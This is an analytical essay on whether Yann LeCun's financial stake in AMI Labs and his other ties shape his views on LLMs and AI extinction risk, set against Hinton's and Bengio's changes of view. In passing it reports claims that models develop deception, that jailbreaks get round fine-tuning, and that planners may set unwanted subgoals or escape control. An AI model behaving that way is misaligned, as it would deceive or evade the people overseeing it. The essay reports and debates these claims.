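Meta did not invest in AMI. LeCun says he told Mark Zuckerberg he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta", and that Zuckerberg answered, "OK, we can work together." Abdullahi reports in *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* that both companies have indicated they are discussing a partnership, and that LeCun has suggested AMI's models might one day run the assistant in Meta's Ray-Ban glasses.

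Many of the people behind AMI came from Meta too. Laurent Solly, AMI's chief operating officer, spent almost 13 years at Meta and was its vice president for Europe. Three other co-founders, Saining Xie, Pascale Fung and Michael Rabbat, worked at FAIR, the Meta laboratory LeCun founded. Nick Clegg, who led Meta's dealings with governments until early 2025, is now a general partner at Hiro Capital. heise online's *Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun* presents him as a co-founder of AMI, while the French Tech Journal's directory lists him only at Hiro, but in either role he gains if AMI does well.

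Meta may become a customer of AMI Labs, which gives LeCun some reason to stay on good terms with it. That doesn't seem to have restrained him much, given what he told the Financial Times about Llama 4 and Alexandr Wang as he was leaving. Meta probably now has little influence on what he says, unless he still owns a lot of its shares.

### Who controls AMI

Soon after AMI was incorporated, its founders divided it into one million shares, some ordinary and the rest preference shares that each carry ten times as many votes. The French Tech Journal's account of the filings doesn't name the holders of either kind.

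If one group owns a fraction *x* of a company's shares, and its shares carry ten votes each while everyone else's carry one, the group holds 10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*) of the votes. That fraction exceeds one half when *x* is more than 1/11, so a group with little more than 9% of the shares could outvote all the other owners together.

The March investors may have changed these terms, but apparently they didn't take control. According to The French Tech Journal's *AMI*, later filings show that the founders kept strong control despite the size of the round, that the investors got standard protections, and that the round closed in two and a half weeks with at least 67 investors. Being able to raise a billion dollars that quickly put the founders in a position to set terms.

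However, "the founders" are at least six people, and the available summaries do not show whether LeCun could outvote the others. The summaries do suggest that outside investors can't easily make him moderate his opinions or remove him for them, which makes him freer in that respect than he was at Meta.

### What his shares might be worth

LeCun's shareholding doesn't appear to be public. A French company of AMI's type must file its articles but can keep its register of shareholders private. The announced figures still give a rough idea of the scale.

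Adding the new money to the pre-money valuation gives $3.5 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion. The new investors paid $1.03 billion of that, so they own about 23%, and the founders and other early holders keep about 77%. Each 1% of the company is worth about $45 million on paper. (The French Tech Journal reports that investors took up only about 94% of the round, probably for technical reasons. If that means 94% of $1.03 billion, the new investors' part falls to just under 22% and the value of each 1% barely moves.)

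The six co-founders probably didn't divide the remaining 77% equally, because start-ups usually set shares aside for employees, founders seldom split equally, and LeCun's name did much to raise the money. An equal split would have given each of them just under 13%, worth about $580 million. A holding anywhere from 5% to 30% would be unsurprising for LeCun. That would be worth between about $230 million and $1.4 billion on paper, and even the low end is more than most scientists could earn in many lifetimes.

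Almost all of it appeared within three months. The original €10,000 of capital was divided into a million shares, or one euro cent per share. If there were still a million shares when the investors arrived, they paid about $3,500 per share.

But LeCun's stake may be hard to sell and is probably worth less than the valuation implies. No stock exchange trades AMI's shares, and private companies generally restrict sales by their founders. A founder may also have to stay for several years before he fully owns all of his shares. Later funding rounds will reduce every existing holder's percentage. Most importantly, the $4.53 billion figure is calculated as if every share were worth what the latest investors paid, but those investors probably bought shares with better terms than the founders' shares have.

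One common protection entitles investors to get their money back before anyone else receives anything if the company is sold cheaply. The table assumes that AMI's investors have this right, which is likely but unconfirmed, and that there are no further funding rounds.

| Founder's holding | Paper value at $4.53 billion | Proceeds if AMI sells for $2 billion | Proceeds if AMI sells for $1 billion |
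|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $227 million | $63 million | Nothing |
| 10% | $453 million | $126 million | Nothing |
| 20% | $906 million | $251 million | Nothing |

In the middle case, the investors would take back their $1.03 billion and leave $970 million for everyone else. A founder with 10% would receive a little over a quarter of the stake's paper value. If the company sold for $1 billion, the founders would get nothing.

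This makes the stake smaller than the headlines suggest, but also more sensitive to opinion. Unlike cash, its value depends on people continuing to believe in world models until the products arrive. LeCun does have time, because AMI had no need to go back to investors soon, even with heavy spending on computers. Digital Journal's *French AI startup AMI announces $1 bn raised in funding* reports that the company planned to hire only 20 to 30 people after the round.

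### His other ties

LeCun's other positions are smaller, but there are a good many of them, and several involve the same people.

LeCun's oldest relevant tie is to Kyutai, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Paris that named him as a scientific adviser when it opened in November 2023. Its founding donors were Xavier Niel, Eric Schmidt and the shipping magnate Rodolphe Saadé. Niel and Schmidt have since invested in AMI, as has the venture arm of Saadé's shipping group. Kyutai sells nothing and publishes its research openly, so LeCun had little to gain financially from the post, but it put him close to future investors.

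Nabla is AMI's first strategic partner. The documented link between the two companies is LeBrun, who founded Nabla and has since handed over its management. LeCun is not known to hold shares in Nabla.

LeCun reportedly became an adviser to Hiro Capital in December 2025, around the time that Clegg joined. Three months later, Hiro helped lead AMI's round. Alpha Intelligence Capital, another AMI investor, also has LeCun and his co-founder Fung as advisers. It is not improper for a fund to back a company whose chairman advises the fund, provided that the fund's own investors know. But it means that not all of the 67 investors were outsiders persuaded by the case for world models.

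In January 2026 he reportedly became chair of a technical research board at Logical Intelligence, an American start-up whose reasoning systems are another alternative to LLMs. This is the most relevant of his smaller ties because it connects him to a second company that benefits if people lose faith in LLMs.

On Friday 10 July 2026, a new venture capital firm called Extelligence Invest presented LeCun as a partner. By that evening he had withdrawn, the firm's website was offline and the fund had collapsed. *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours* (Dina, 2026) reports that the reason given was undisclosed "exclusive relationships" with other funds. This suggests that people around the fund had commitments that outsiders couldn't see, so any public list of LeCun's interests, including this one, is probably incomplete.

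On 5 August he joined 224 Ventures instead. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the firm manages over $100 million and plans to invest $1 million to $5 million at a time in young AI companies. Unlike his stake in AMI, this one could benefit from progress in LLMs, because the fund is looking for early-stage AI applications, many of which run on LLMs, as well as robotics and new kinds of model. If LLMs keep improving, LeCun may lose money on AMI and make some of it back through 224 Ventures. He could lose money on both if governments restrict AI or the public turns against it.

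By October he had also joined the scientific advisory board of Cellular Intelligence, which applies AI to medicine, according to The French Tech Journal. That role has no obvious bearing on the dispute over AI risk.

### The claim that changed sides

LeCun's claim that LLMs are a dead end was awkward at Meta, but it is now the main reason to invest in his company. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that at a Paris conference in July 2026, he explained in one talk why he thinks LLMs are a dead end and why he had left Meta to build world models at AMI. If LLMs can learn to run robots and factories, investors have little reason to pay billions for a laboratory without a product.

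LeCun held this opinion long before AMI existed, so it cannot have originated with the company. But AMI gives him more to lose by abandoning it. If he had announced in 2024 that LLMs had surprised him again and that he now expected them to reach human-level intelligence, he would have lost some face and pleased his employer. The same announcement today would reduce the value of his shares and embarrass his co-founders, and at least 67 investors would want an explanation.

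So his statements about LLMs since the end of 2025 deserve more skepticism than his earlier ones, even where the words are identical. This is especially true when he responds to evidence against his view. The French Tech Journal notes that he and Gary Marcus, another well-known critic of LLMs, now say they meant a "pure LLM". The distinction may be fair, but it is also convenient, because it lets him maintain his claim despite the success of systems that combine an LLM with other tools. However, it also weakens AMI's sales pitch, because rivals that no longer build pure LLMs could succeed even if pure LLMs fail.

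### Does calm about AI risk pay AMI?

It is harder to tell whether LeCun's statements about AI's dangers reflect his business interests. At Sciences Po, a university in Paris, he rejected a pause in AI development and warned that safety fears could entrench the industry's dominant firms. People may naturally suspect that he is protecting his company, since any AI developer would dislike a pause.

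For AMI that is only partly true. Rules on advanced AI tend to apply to the largest models, and AMI's are small. California's SB 1047, for example, had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As a rule of thumb, training an LLM takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a model with 8 billion parameters would reach the threshold only after about 2 quadrillion tokens, some 160 times the leaked figure for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because a world model learns from video instead of text, but AMI's published work is far below such a limit. A law of this kind would have burdened OpenAI, Google and Meta but not AMI. Even a pause in training the biggest models would give a late starter time to catch up.

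A broader slowdown could hurt AMI. Investors might pull back from AI, and a licensing system that covered every developer would burden a start-up more than Google. LeCun's warning about dominant firms therefore suits a newcomer's interests, though he also opposed such rules when he worked for one of those firms. AMI also has enough money to train much larger models if it decides it needs them.

LeCun thinks that fear hurts the whole AI industry. He volunteered to Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". By that account, public calm is good for AI companies, including his own. This is the best evidence for suspecting that his business interests influence his views on AI risk.

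AMI could also profit from alarm about other companies' AI. It advertises systems that are "controllable and safe", and one of its lead investors repeats the phrase in Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026). LeCun, its chairman, would only have to say that LLMs are dangerous, that they can't be made safe, and that he is building the alternative. He has the credentials to be believed, and Bengio's success in raising money for LawZero shows that some funders respond to such a case. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave LeCun an ideal opportunity to make it. He played the attack down instead, which would be a strange choice if he were simply saying whatever helped AMI.

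LeCun probably gives up little by not stoking fear of AI. AMI wants to sell to manufacturers, carmakers and hospitals. They care whether a machine will damage a production line or harm a patient, and he can promise them reliability without mentioning extinction. He still gets part of the benefit of a fear campaign, since blaming the sandboxes makes his competitors look careless. Such a campaign might spread fear to AMI's own world models, because a frightened legislator or investor may not care how they differ from LLMs. A shrewd chairman could easily decide that staying calm was better for the company.

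His dismissal of extinction risk seems to help AMI a little, through its effect on the general mood about AI, but also to deprive it of a modestly useful sales argument. Neither effect is large enough to explain an opinion he holds so firmly. His interest in AMI is therefore a good reason to be wary of what he says about LLMs, but a rather poor one for ignoring what he says about catastrophe. When he worked at Meta, his interest in the company was a better reason to doubt him on catastrophe than on LLMs.

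LeCun's calm about the near future rests largely on his low opinion of LLMs. What he stands to gain from AMI Labs is a reason to discount that opinion, and therefore also the reassurance he bases on it. This particular problem doesn't affect his arguments that don't depend on LLMs, such as the one that intelligence brings no desire to dominate.

The system in AMI's October paper plans by having its upper levels set subgoals for the lower ones. This is harmless in a maze, where a subgoal is just a place to reach on the way to the exit. But Hinton fears that cleverer machines will set subgoals their users never wanted. LeCun has long answered that designers can build limits into such a planner's objective. If AMI succeeds, it will be selling increasingly capable planners to customers who will want to know which of the two men is right. LeCun will then have a much more direct commercial interest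 in the answer than he has today.

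## Whether the three men's views changed with their jobs

If a job produces an opinion, the opinion should appear or shift at about the time the job begins. All three prizewinners have changed jobs since 2013 and have talked publicly about AI's dangers, so a reader can compare the dates of their jobs with the dates of their opinions.

### University chairs and company money

Hinton has taught at Toronto for most of the time since 1987. In 2013 Google bought his company, and for the next ten years he worked for both Google and the university, spending more of his time at Google. In May 2014 LeCun wrote on Reddit that Hinton "spends more time at Google than in Toronto now" (FastML, *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*). Hinton left Google in May 2023. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) describes him as an emeritus professor and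 a co-founder of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto.

Hinton has a smaller tie that conflicts with his warnings. In 2021 he invested in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds LLMs and that his former protégé Nick Frosst co-founded. Whether he still owns the shares isn't public. If he does, the government action he asks for would probably lose him money.

Bengio has been on the faculty in Montreal since 1993. He founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and directed its research until 2025. In 2016 he co-founded Element AI, a company that turned AI research into business products. It sold its operations to the American software firm ServiceNow in 2020, and he stayed as an adviser to ServiceNow. He also once advised Microsoft and collaborated with IBM, according to Fortune. So for years he had a modest commercial interest in businesses adopting AI.

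Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), it grew out of Mila and will spend its new government money on more researchers, a Berlin office and computing capacity in Canada. The total may be less than $300 million, since LawZero (2026) announced "up to" CAN$300 million. Bengio has no shares to sell because LawZero is a nonprofit, but he still has an interest in keeping it running.

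LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself "from market and government pressures". Taking so much money from two governments makes it harder to avoid government pressure. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised LawZero for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", which is a different aim from preventing extinction. A government that wants a national AI industry might not welcome advice to halt the technology. LawZero's funding therefore gives Bengio little reason to say that nobody should build AI.

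LawZero's private donors include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Eric Schmidt also invested in AMI Labs.

People often describe the dispute as academics against a corporate scientist, which fits the present much better than the past. LeCun now chairs a company that intends to sell AI, and neither Hinton nor Bengio works for one. But LeCun has also been a professor at New York University for longer than he has held any of his corporate jobs. From 2013 to 2023, he and Hinton had nearly the same arrangement, each with a university post and a salary from an advertising company that was spending heavily on AI. They ended that period with opposite opinions about extinction, and Hinton changed his view while Google was still paying him.

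### LeCun's view while he worked for Meta

LeCun's earliest known remarks on existential risk also come from that Reddit session in May 2014, when he had been at Facebook for five months. They are milder than his recent ones. Someone asked him about Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" project, an early attempt to work out how to make a superhuman machine reliably good for people. LeCun replied that machines intelligent enough to pose an existential risk were still "very, very far" off, so there was time to think about it. But he called it "a problem we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology. He also wrote that AI "will not happen one day out of the blue", because progress would be gradual.

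The three men's views were not far apart in January 2015, when all of them signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter called for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, and it was cautious enough that people could sign it without believing AI would lead to catastrophe.

A year later LeCun sounded more impatient. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a Facebook post in which he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and said any risk of one was at least a few decades away. He wrote that robots could take over only if engineers made many stupid mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that you couldn't turn off.

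He then suggested a remedy for people who were worried, though he said it was not really serious. If somebody built a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow AI designed only to destroy it. Given equal computing power, the narrow AI would win because its opponent would have to devote part of its effort to taking over the world. Eight years later he made much the same argument seriously, when he told Perrigo that "smarter, good AIs" would defeat a malicious one.

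Luke Muehlhauser had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded to study this danger. He answered that his own side had also been saying it was probably decades off. He also objected that LeCun had the wrong danger in mind, since nobody he knew was worried about malevolence. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that a system optimising for a goal that mentions only some of the things people care about will often push the rest to extreme values. Such a system could do great harm without any ill will. Hinton makes a similar point about subgoals today, so LeCun has known the objection for at least ten years.

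His other remarks from that period are similar. City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reports that he said of an AI catastrophe, "I'm not saying that it's impossible", but that people would have to be very stupid to let it happen. He made the remark in a question session on Quora. In *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, Castellanos (2017) reports that he said researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence.

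In 2019 LeCun put more weight on an argument that doesn't depend on dates. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to rule, any more than horns do. LeCun later gave Perrigo the same argument about evolution and dominance.

LeCun already had his reply when the public alarm began in 2023. He rejected calls for a pause, saying governments should regulate products but not research. In June, at a Meta event in Paris, he told the BBC that the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control was "preposterously ridiculous" (Mogg, *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*). He agreed that AI would surpass human intelligence but thought it would take years if not decades. Even then, he said, it would run in a data centre "with an off switch", and people wouldn't build a system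 if they realised it wasn't safe.

In 2024 LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that fear of AI was "complete B.S." PC Gamer's headline on the interview described this as the attitude to expect from a company with so much "skin in the AI game". LeCun had been saying nearly the same thing since 2016, when Meta had far less at stake, so the company's interests don't explain his view well, though it is reasonable to suspect Meta of that motive.

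LeCun's last notable exchange on the subject as a Meta employee was with Hinton. In August 2025 Hinton suggested that people might survive a superintelligent AI if its builders gave it something like a mother's instinct to care for them. LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. He would build systems that could pursue only the objectives people gave them, subject to guardrails, the most important being submission to humans and empathy. The two men agree more than their headlines suggest about what a safe system would need, but they disagree about how hard it would be to build one.

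LeCun's conclusion stayed the same through all of this, but his tone and his main argument changed. Something to "take very seriously" in 2014 was ridiculous to him by 2023. In 2014 he relied most on the argument that the machines were very far off, so there was time. That reason for calm should weaken as the machines get closer, and by his own estimates they did. His later arguments, about drives and off switches, do not depend on how soon the machines arrive.

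LeCun published his argument about drives in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone was pressing him to defend the claim that human-level AI was distant. This timing makes it less likely that he adopted the new argument to keep his conclusion after his earlier reasons had weakened.

### What he has said since, and in Seoul

By early 2026 LeCun was chairing AMI Labs, and his view of the risk had not noticeably changed. In a conversation he published with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, he said there was "no question" that machines would one day match human intelligence in all domains. He expected scientists to direct them much as a professor directs doctoral students, even where the machines were better at solving problems. "We will still be their boss," he said. He presented this as a description of how people use tools, and didn't explain what would keep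 the arrangement in place if the machines had goals that conflicted with it.

LeCun made his fullest recent statement in Seoul on 12 October 2026, on a panel about industrial AI. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that the speakers advised South Korea to put AI into its factories, ships and machinery rather than compete with American spending on computing. AMI is looking for customers in those industries. Another speaker, Anthony Annunziata, co-founded the AI Alliance, which, like LeCun, had objected to SB 1047. LeCun was therefore among people likely to agree with him, and he was promoting his company's technology when he dismissed the danger.

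LeCun called a takeover science fiction. 박 reports that he also said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them further on selected examples) so that they don't give dangerous answers. He sounds less sure of fine-tuning in a Chinese account, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), where he concedes that users can "jailbreak" an LLM by finding prompts that get round its safety rules, and that fine-tuning alone can't fully constrain its behaviour. The two reports are compatible if he meant that fine-tuning helps but doesn't guarantee anything.

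The audience had reason to ask, since attackers using AI had recently hit South Korea's financial industry. LeCun blamed poor security, as he had after the attack on Hugging Face. He said AI may help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders usually have more resources and can share what they learn more openly.

LeCun proposed a different kind of AI system as the remedy, one that would work towards goals and could check its plans against safety limits before acting. He admitted that this isn't simple but considered it a problem engineers can solve.

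A planner of the type AMI is developing could do this by discarding every sequence of actions whose predicted results break a limit, then picking the best of the rest. An LLM that produces its answer one word at a time has no such step built in. But the check can only catch harm that the system predicts and that someone wrote into the limits. A limit such as "do not harm anyone" also has to be turned into something a computer can measure, which brings back Russell's problem of the things that a goal leaves out. LeCun's proposal is serious and would probably make many machines safer, but he has not shown that it would work on a system much cleverer than the people writing the limits.

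In Seoul, LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually. He had made the same argument on Reddit twelve years earlier, so it can't have come from his work at AMI. He also said that LLMs are hard to constrain, while planners check themselves. That contrast is older than AMI too, but it now helps promote his product. He had a chance to use it that way after the Hugging Face attack and didn't. He came closer in Seoul, although he still wouldn't call the rival systems a threat to humanity.

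### When Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton was uneasy about AI long before he left Google. In 2015 The New Yorker reported a conversation between him and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the risk widely known. Hinton said he didn't expect superintelligent machines before 2070, but he was not hopeful, because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

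In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton mainly changed his estimate of when AI would become more intelligent than people. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether this would happen, and that he now thought it was very close. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had impressed him. He estimated that the largest LLMs had at most about a trillion connections, against some 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. That suggested to him that the computer's method of learning might be better than the brain's.

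Digital systems can also share what they learn more efficiently than people can. A thousand copies of a model can each study different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy learns from all the data. People have to explain things to each other in sentences, which is much slower. Hinton had assumed for years that making networks more like brains would make them better. He came to think that they might already be better in a way that brains could never match.

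Geoffrey Hinton began talking publicly about the risk of human extinction while Google was still paying him. When CBS asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered, "That's not inconceivable." The interview was circulating by April 2023, and he left Google in May, so the remark, though cautious, went against his own interest.

LeCun doesn't seem to have noticed how much his friends' views had changed. In a Facebook discussion that spring, he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed a letter calling for a pause and that Hinton had told CBS what he thought. By the end of May, both men had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

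Bengio's change of view is better evidence than Hinton's, because his job did not change with it. In March 2023 he was the first signatory of the letter calling for a six-month pause. He was already a Montreal professor and the scientific director of Mila, and he kept both posts for another two years. He had no safety organisation to fund. By then he thought his life's work might contribute to a disaster, and he told the BBC he felt "lost".

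His reasons were much like Hinton's. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that researchers, himself included, had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might take only years or decades. According to Mogg, he said the systems of that time were nowhere near able to destroy humanity, but that more advanced versions might be "catastrophic" and that there was "too much uncertainty" about the next few years. He has also said that he became more concerned as he read more about the subject.

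Both men changed their views because they thought superhuman AI would arrive sooner than they had expected. Neither needed to discover a new way it could be dangerous. LeCun saw the same systems but concluded that LLMs would not reach human intelligence. He and Hinton could both regard the problem as distant in 2014, but since 2023 they have disagreed about whether it still is.

### Jobs and views by date

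The table puts the three men's jobs beside what they said at the time. LeCun also had his New York University chair throughout.

| Date | Speaker and post | View of existential risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory | Very far off, but a problem to take very seriously | LeCun on Reddit |
| 2015 | Hinton, Google and Toronto | Superhuman AI not before 2070; not hopeful about how governments would use it | The New Yorker |
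| February 2016 | LeCun, Facebook | "Extremely unlikely", and decades away if it comes at all | Muehlhauser |
| April 2017 | LeCun, Facebook | Robots won't take over any time soon | Castellanos |
| September 2019 | LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist | AI has no survival instinct and so no urge to dominate | LeCun |
| March 2023 | Bengio, Montreal and Mila | Calls for a six-month pause | Fortune |
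| Spring 2023 | Hinton, still at Google | Wiping out humanity is "not inconceivable" | Mogg |
| May 2023 | Hinton, just after leaving Google, and Bengio, still at Mila | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Fortune |
| June 2023 | LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist | Losing control of AI is a "preposterously ridiculous" idea | Mogg |
| 2024 | LeCun, Meta | Fear of AI is "complete B.S." | PC Gamer |
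| June 2025 | Hinton, emeritus professor | Superintelligent AI might act outside human control | Kalvapalle |
| June 2025 | Bengio, Montreal and the new LawZero | Leading models are developing dangerous behaviour, including deception | BetaKit |
| August 2025 | LeCun, in his last months at Meta | Guardrails built into AI's objectives would keep it safe | LeCun on LinkedIn |
| Early 2026 | LeCun, AMI Labs | AI will match people in every domain and they will still direct it | LeCun and Manyika |
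| September 2026 | Hinton, emeritus professor | A 10% chance of extinction seems not unreasonable | 凤凰网 |
| September 2026 | Bengio, Montreal and LawZero | The destruction of humanity is possible, as "one extreme" | The Korea Times |
| October 2026 | LeCun, AMI Labs | An AI takeover is science fiction | 박 |

### What LeCun's consistency rules out

The crudest accusation against LeCun is that he says what his employer wants. If that were true, his opinions should have changed when he moved from Meta to AMI. His view of LLMs did not change, although Meta was staking its future on them and AMI needs investors to doubt them. Real life rarely provides better evidence against such an accusation.

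LeCun's move from Meta to AMI was a much weaker test of whether his views on extinction depended on his job. There was no real gap between the two jobs, and both companies would prefer a calm public, so a paid advocate would have had no reason to change his story.

LeCun had some kind of corporate stake whenever he gave a recorded opinion on existential risk, so his views with a stake cannot be compared with his views without one. No technology giant was paying him a salary during the ten years he spent at New York University before joining Facebook, but he is not known to have said anything about existential risk in that period, when few people were asking.

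LeCun's stake did grow, though, which supports the view that he is independent. In 2014 Facebook used AI mainly for tasks like recognising faces and ranking posts. It had no LLM to give away and no bill like SB 1047 to fight, so it gained almost nothing from public calm about extinction. The first bill that seriously threatened its models came ten years after LeCun's answers on Reddit. He had been calling the risk remote throughout that time, so Meta's lobbying needs can't be why he first took that view.

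LeCun's ties to Meta might have made him more dismissive. In his 2014 answer he talked about taking the problem very seriously. He stopped saying this while he worked for the company, which would later have found it inconvenient. But an innocent explanation fits the dates equally well. Bostrom's book came out in the summer of 2014, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking then warned the public about AI, and reporters began asking LeCun about killer robots. By the 2016 post he was already answering people he thought were talking nonsense. Public quarrels harden most people's opinions, whoever employs them. Both causes probably contributed.

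### Choosing a job that suits the view

Opinions can also match jobs without money having changed anyone's mind, because people choose work that fits what they already believe, and employers hire people who believe in the work.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 100 AI researchers, 50 are worried about extinction, 50 are calm, and none ever changes their mind. Companies building AI attract 30 of the calm ones and 10 of the worried ones, and the other 60 stay at universities.

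| | Calm | Worried | Share who are calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Universities | 20 | 40 | 33% |

None of these researchers changed what they said for money. The companies ended up with the people who didn't mind working there, so a survey of the group would show company scientists more than twice as likely as the others to be calm about AI risk. A reader of that survey might well conclude, wrongly, that salaries had corrupted them.

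LeCun certainly chooses jobs this way where his research is concerned. Dina reports that he left Meta to build world models. His opinion about risk probably played a part in his earlier choices too. A scientist who expected AI to kill everyone would have been less likely to accept Facebook's invitation to start a laboratory in 2013, and Facebook would have been less likely to offer it. We would expect someone who picks employers that suit him to hold a constant opinion, so LeCun's consistency is not evidence against this explanation.

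People's views on AI risk match their jobs only loosely. Anthropic's founders warn about catastrophe and build some of the most powerful models in the world. Hinton was gloomy about AI in 2015 but stayed at Google for another eight years because he enjoyed the work. Frosst, Hinton's former protégé, makes his living from LLMs and falls somewhere in the middle. In a June 2025 debate in Toronto, Frosst agreed with Hinton that safety was important but disagreed about the size and nature of the risks.

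If LeCun chose his jobs to suit his opinion, his working in industry is almost no evidence about whether the opinion is true, so it shouldn't count against him much. But the same reasoning weakens an argument sceptics often make, that the people who build AI aren't worried. In the example, three-quarters of the people building AI are calm, but that figure is worthless as evidence because it only reflects who took the jobs. Pointing out that nearly everybody at a safety institute believes in the danger has the same weakness.

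A job can still influence people who chose it because it suited their views. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta among colleagues who had also chosen to build AI, and at AMI he works with people who hold shares whose value depends on his being right. Even if his opinion came first, he would lose more by changing it now than he would have in 2013.

### The same suspicion for Hinton and Bengio

The order of events supports the independence of Hinton and Bengio, the two who warn about AI risk. Hinton changed his mind, spoke about it publicly and then gave up his job. Bengio changed his mind and founded LawZero more than two years later. The offer of CAN$300 million came three and a half years after he signed the letter calling for a pause, which makes it unlikely that he invented the danger to get a grant.

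A reader who becomes warier of LeCun's remarks about LLMs from the moment he founded AMI has to do the same with Bengio's remarks about danger from June 2025, when he launched LawZero. Bengio already held his opinion by then, but it would now be harder for him to drop. If he decided next year that the risk was small, he would have to tell two governments that they had paid for a solution to a minor problem. His statements from 2023 are therefore better evidence of what he thinks than his recent ones, even where he uses the same words.

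Bengio gave AFP his "losing control" interview on a Tuesday in September 2026, and Canada and Germany announced their funding for LawZero the next day. If LeCun had given an interview about the failings of LLMs the day before AMI announced a funding round, his critics would have mentioned it. The coincidence doesn't mean much, because the governments must have decided before the interview and Bengio had been giving similar warnings for years. In the interview he was also careful to call the destruction of humanity "an extreme", and he said that a shutdown of the banking system would be bad enough. But Bengio now heads an organisation, and people in that position do give interviews when they have something to announce.

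Bengio has also chosen his surroundings. Many of LawZero's researchers have links to Mila, and people who dismiss the risk of extinction as science fiction are unlikely to apply. He will hear fewer good objections to his views there than he would in an ordinary computer science department, just as LeCun will hear few at AMI.

Hinton has fewer competing interests to explain than the other two. He has no organisation to fund, and his view has grown more urgent in the years when no company employed him. He is the only one of the three whose views can be meaningfully compared before and after a job change. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and he left Google in May, so it's impossible to separate the effect of leaving from the effect of seeing GPT-4. He was also 75, an age at which most people lose less by giving up a salary than a younger colleague would. His warnings about AI have brought him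 a much larger audience than his explanations of how it learns ever did.

Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind also shouldn't be treated as two independent judgments. The two have been friends for more than thirty years, and they changed their minds within months of each other after seeing the same few products. They may both have responded sensibly to the same evidence, or each may have made it easier for the other to say something alarming. LeCun has been their friend for just as long and heard the same arguments, but he wasn't persuaded.

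## How far a stake should lower trust in an expert

How much an expert's stake should lower a listener's trust in him depends on whether she is relying on his word or on an argument she can check herself.

### When a motive matters

A *circumstantial ad hominem* is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of the speaker's circumstances, such as his job or investments, instead of answering it. The *genetic fallacy* is the broader mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. Someone who says "LeCun only thinks that because he worked for Meta" to refute his view commits both.

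A speaker's stake matters when the listener has only the speaker's word. When LeCun says he isn't worried "at all" about extinction, he offers his own judgement as evidence, which is useful only if that judgement follows the facts. A stake is a reason to suspect that it doesn't. A lawyer may reasonably ask who is paying a witness, but the question is irrelevant to a proof in geometry because readers can check the proof themselves.

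LeCun has also made arguments that anyone can check without knowing who employed him. In 2024 he told Lex Fridman that an LLM's errors accumulate as it writes. Suppose each token has a small chance *e* of sending the answer off course, the errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still sound is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one error per 1,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be sound 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that the model never recovers is weak, because current models often go back and correct their mistakes.

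*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) applies the argument from motive to sceptics, holding that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. It compares the industry to oil companies that denied climate change. Such motives could plausibly lead a sceptic into error, but they can't show that any sceptic is wrong. The oil companies' motives explain their denial so well because climate scientists had established the warming from separate evidence, whereas nobody has a comparable measurement of the risk of extinction from AI.

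Even when an expert's arguments are all sound, a stake can distort the debate by influencing which ones he presents. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Meta has published studies suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. Each finding may be true, but together they give too favorable a picture of the company if it withholds less favorable ones. So it is worth checking the arguments of an expert with a stake and also looking for any he left out.

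### A worked example

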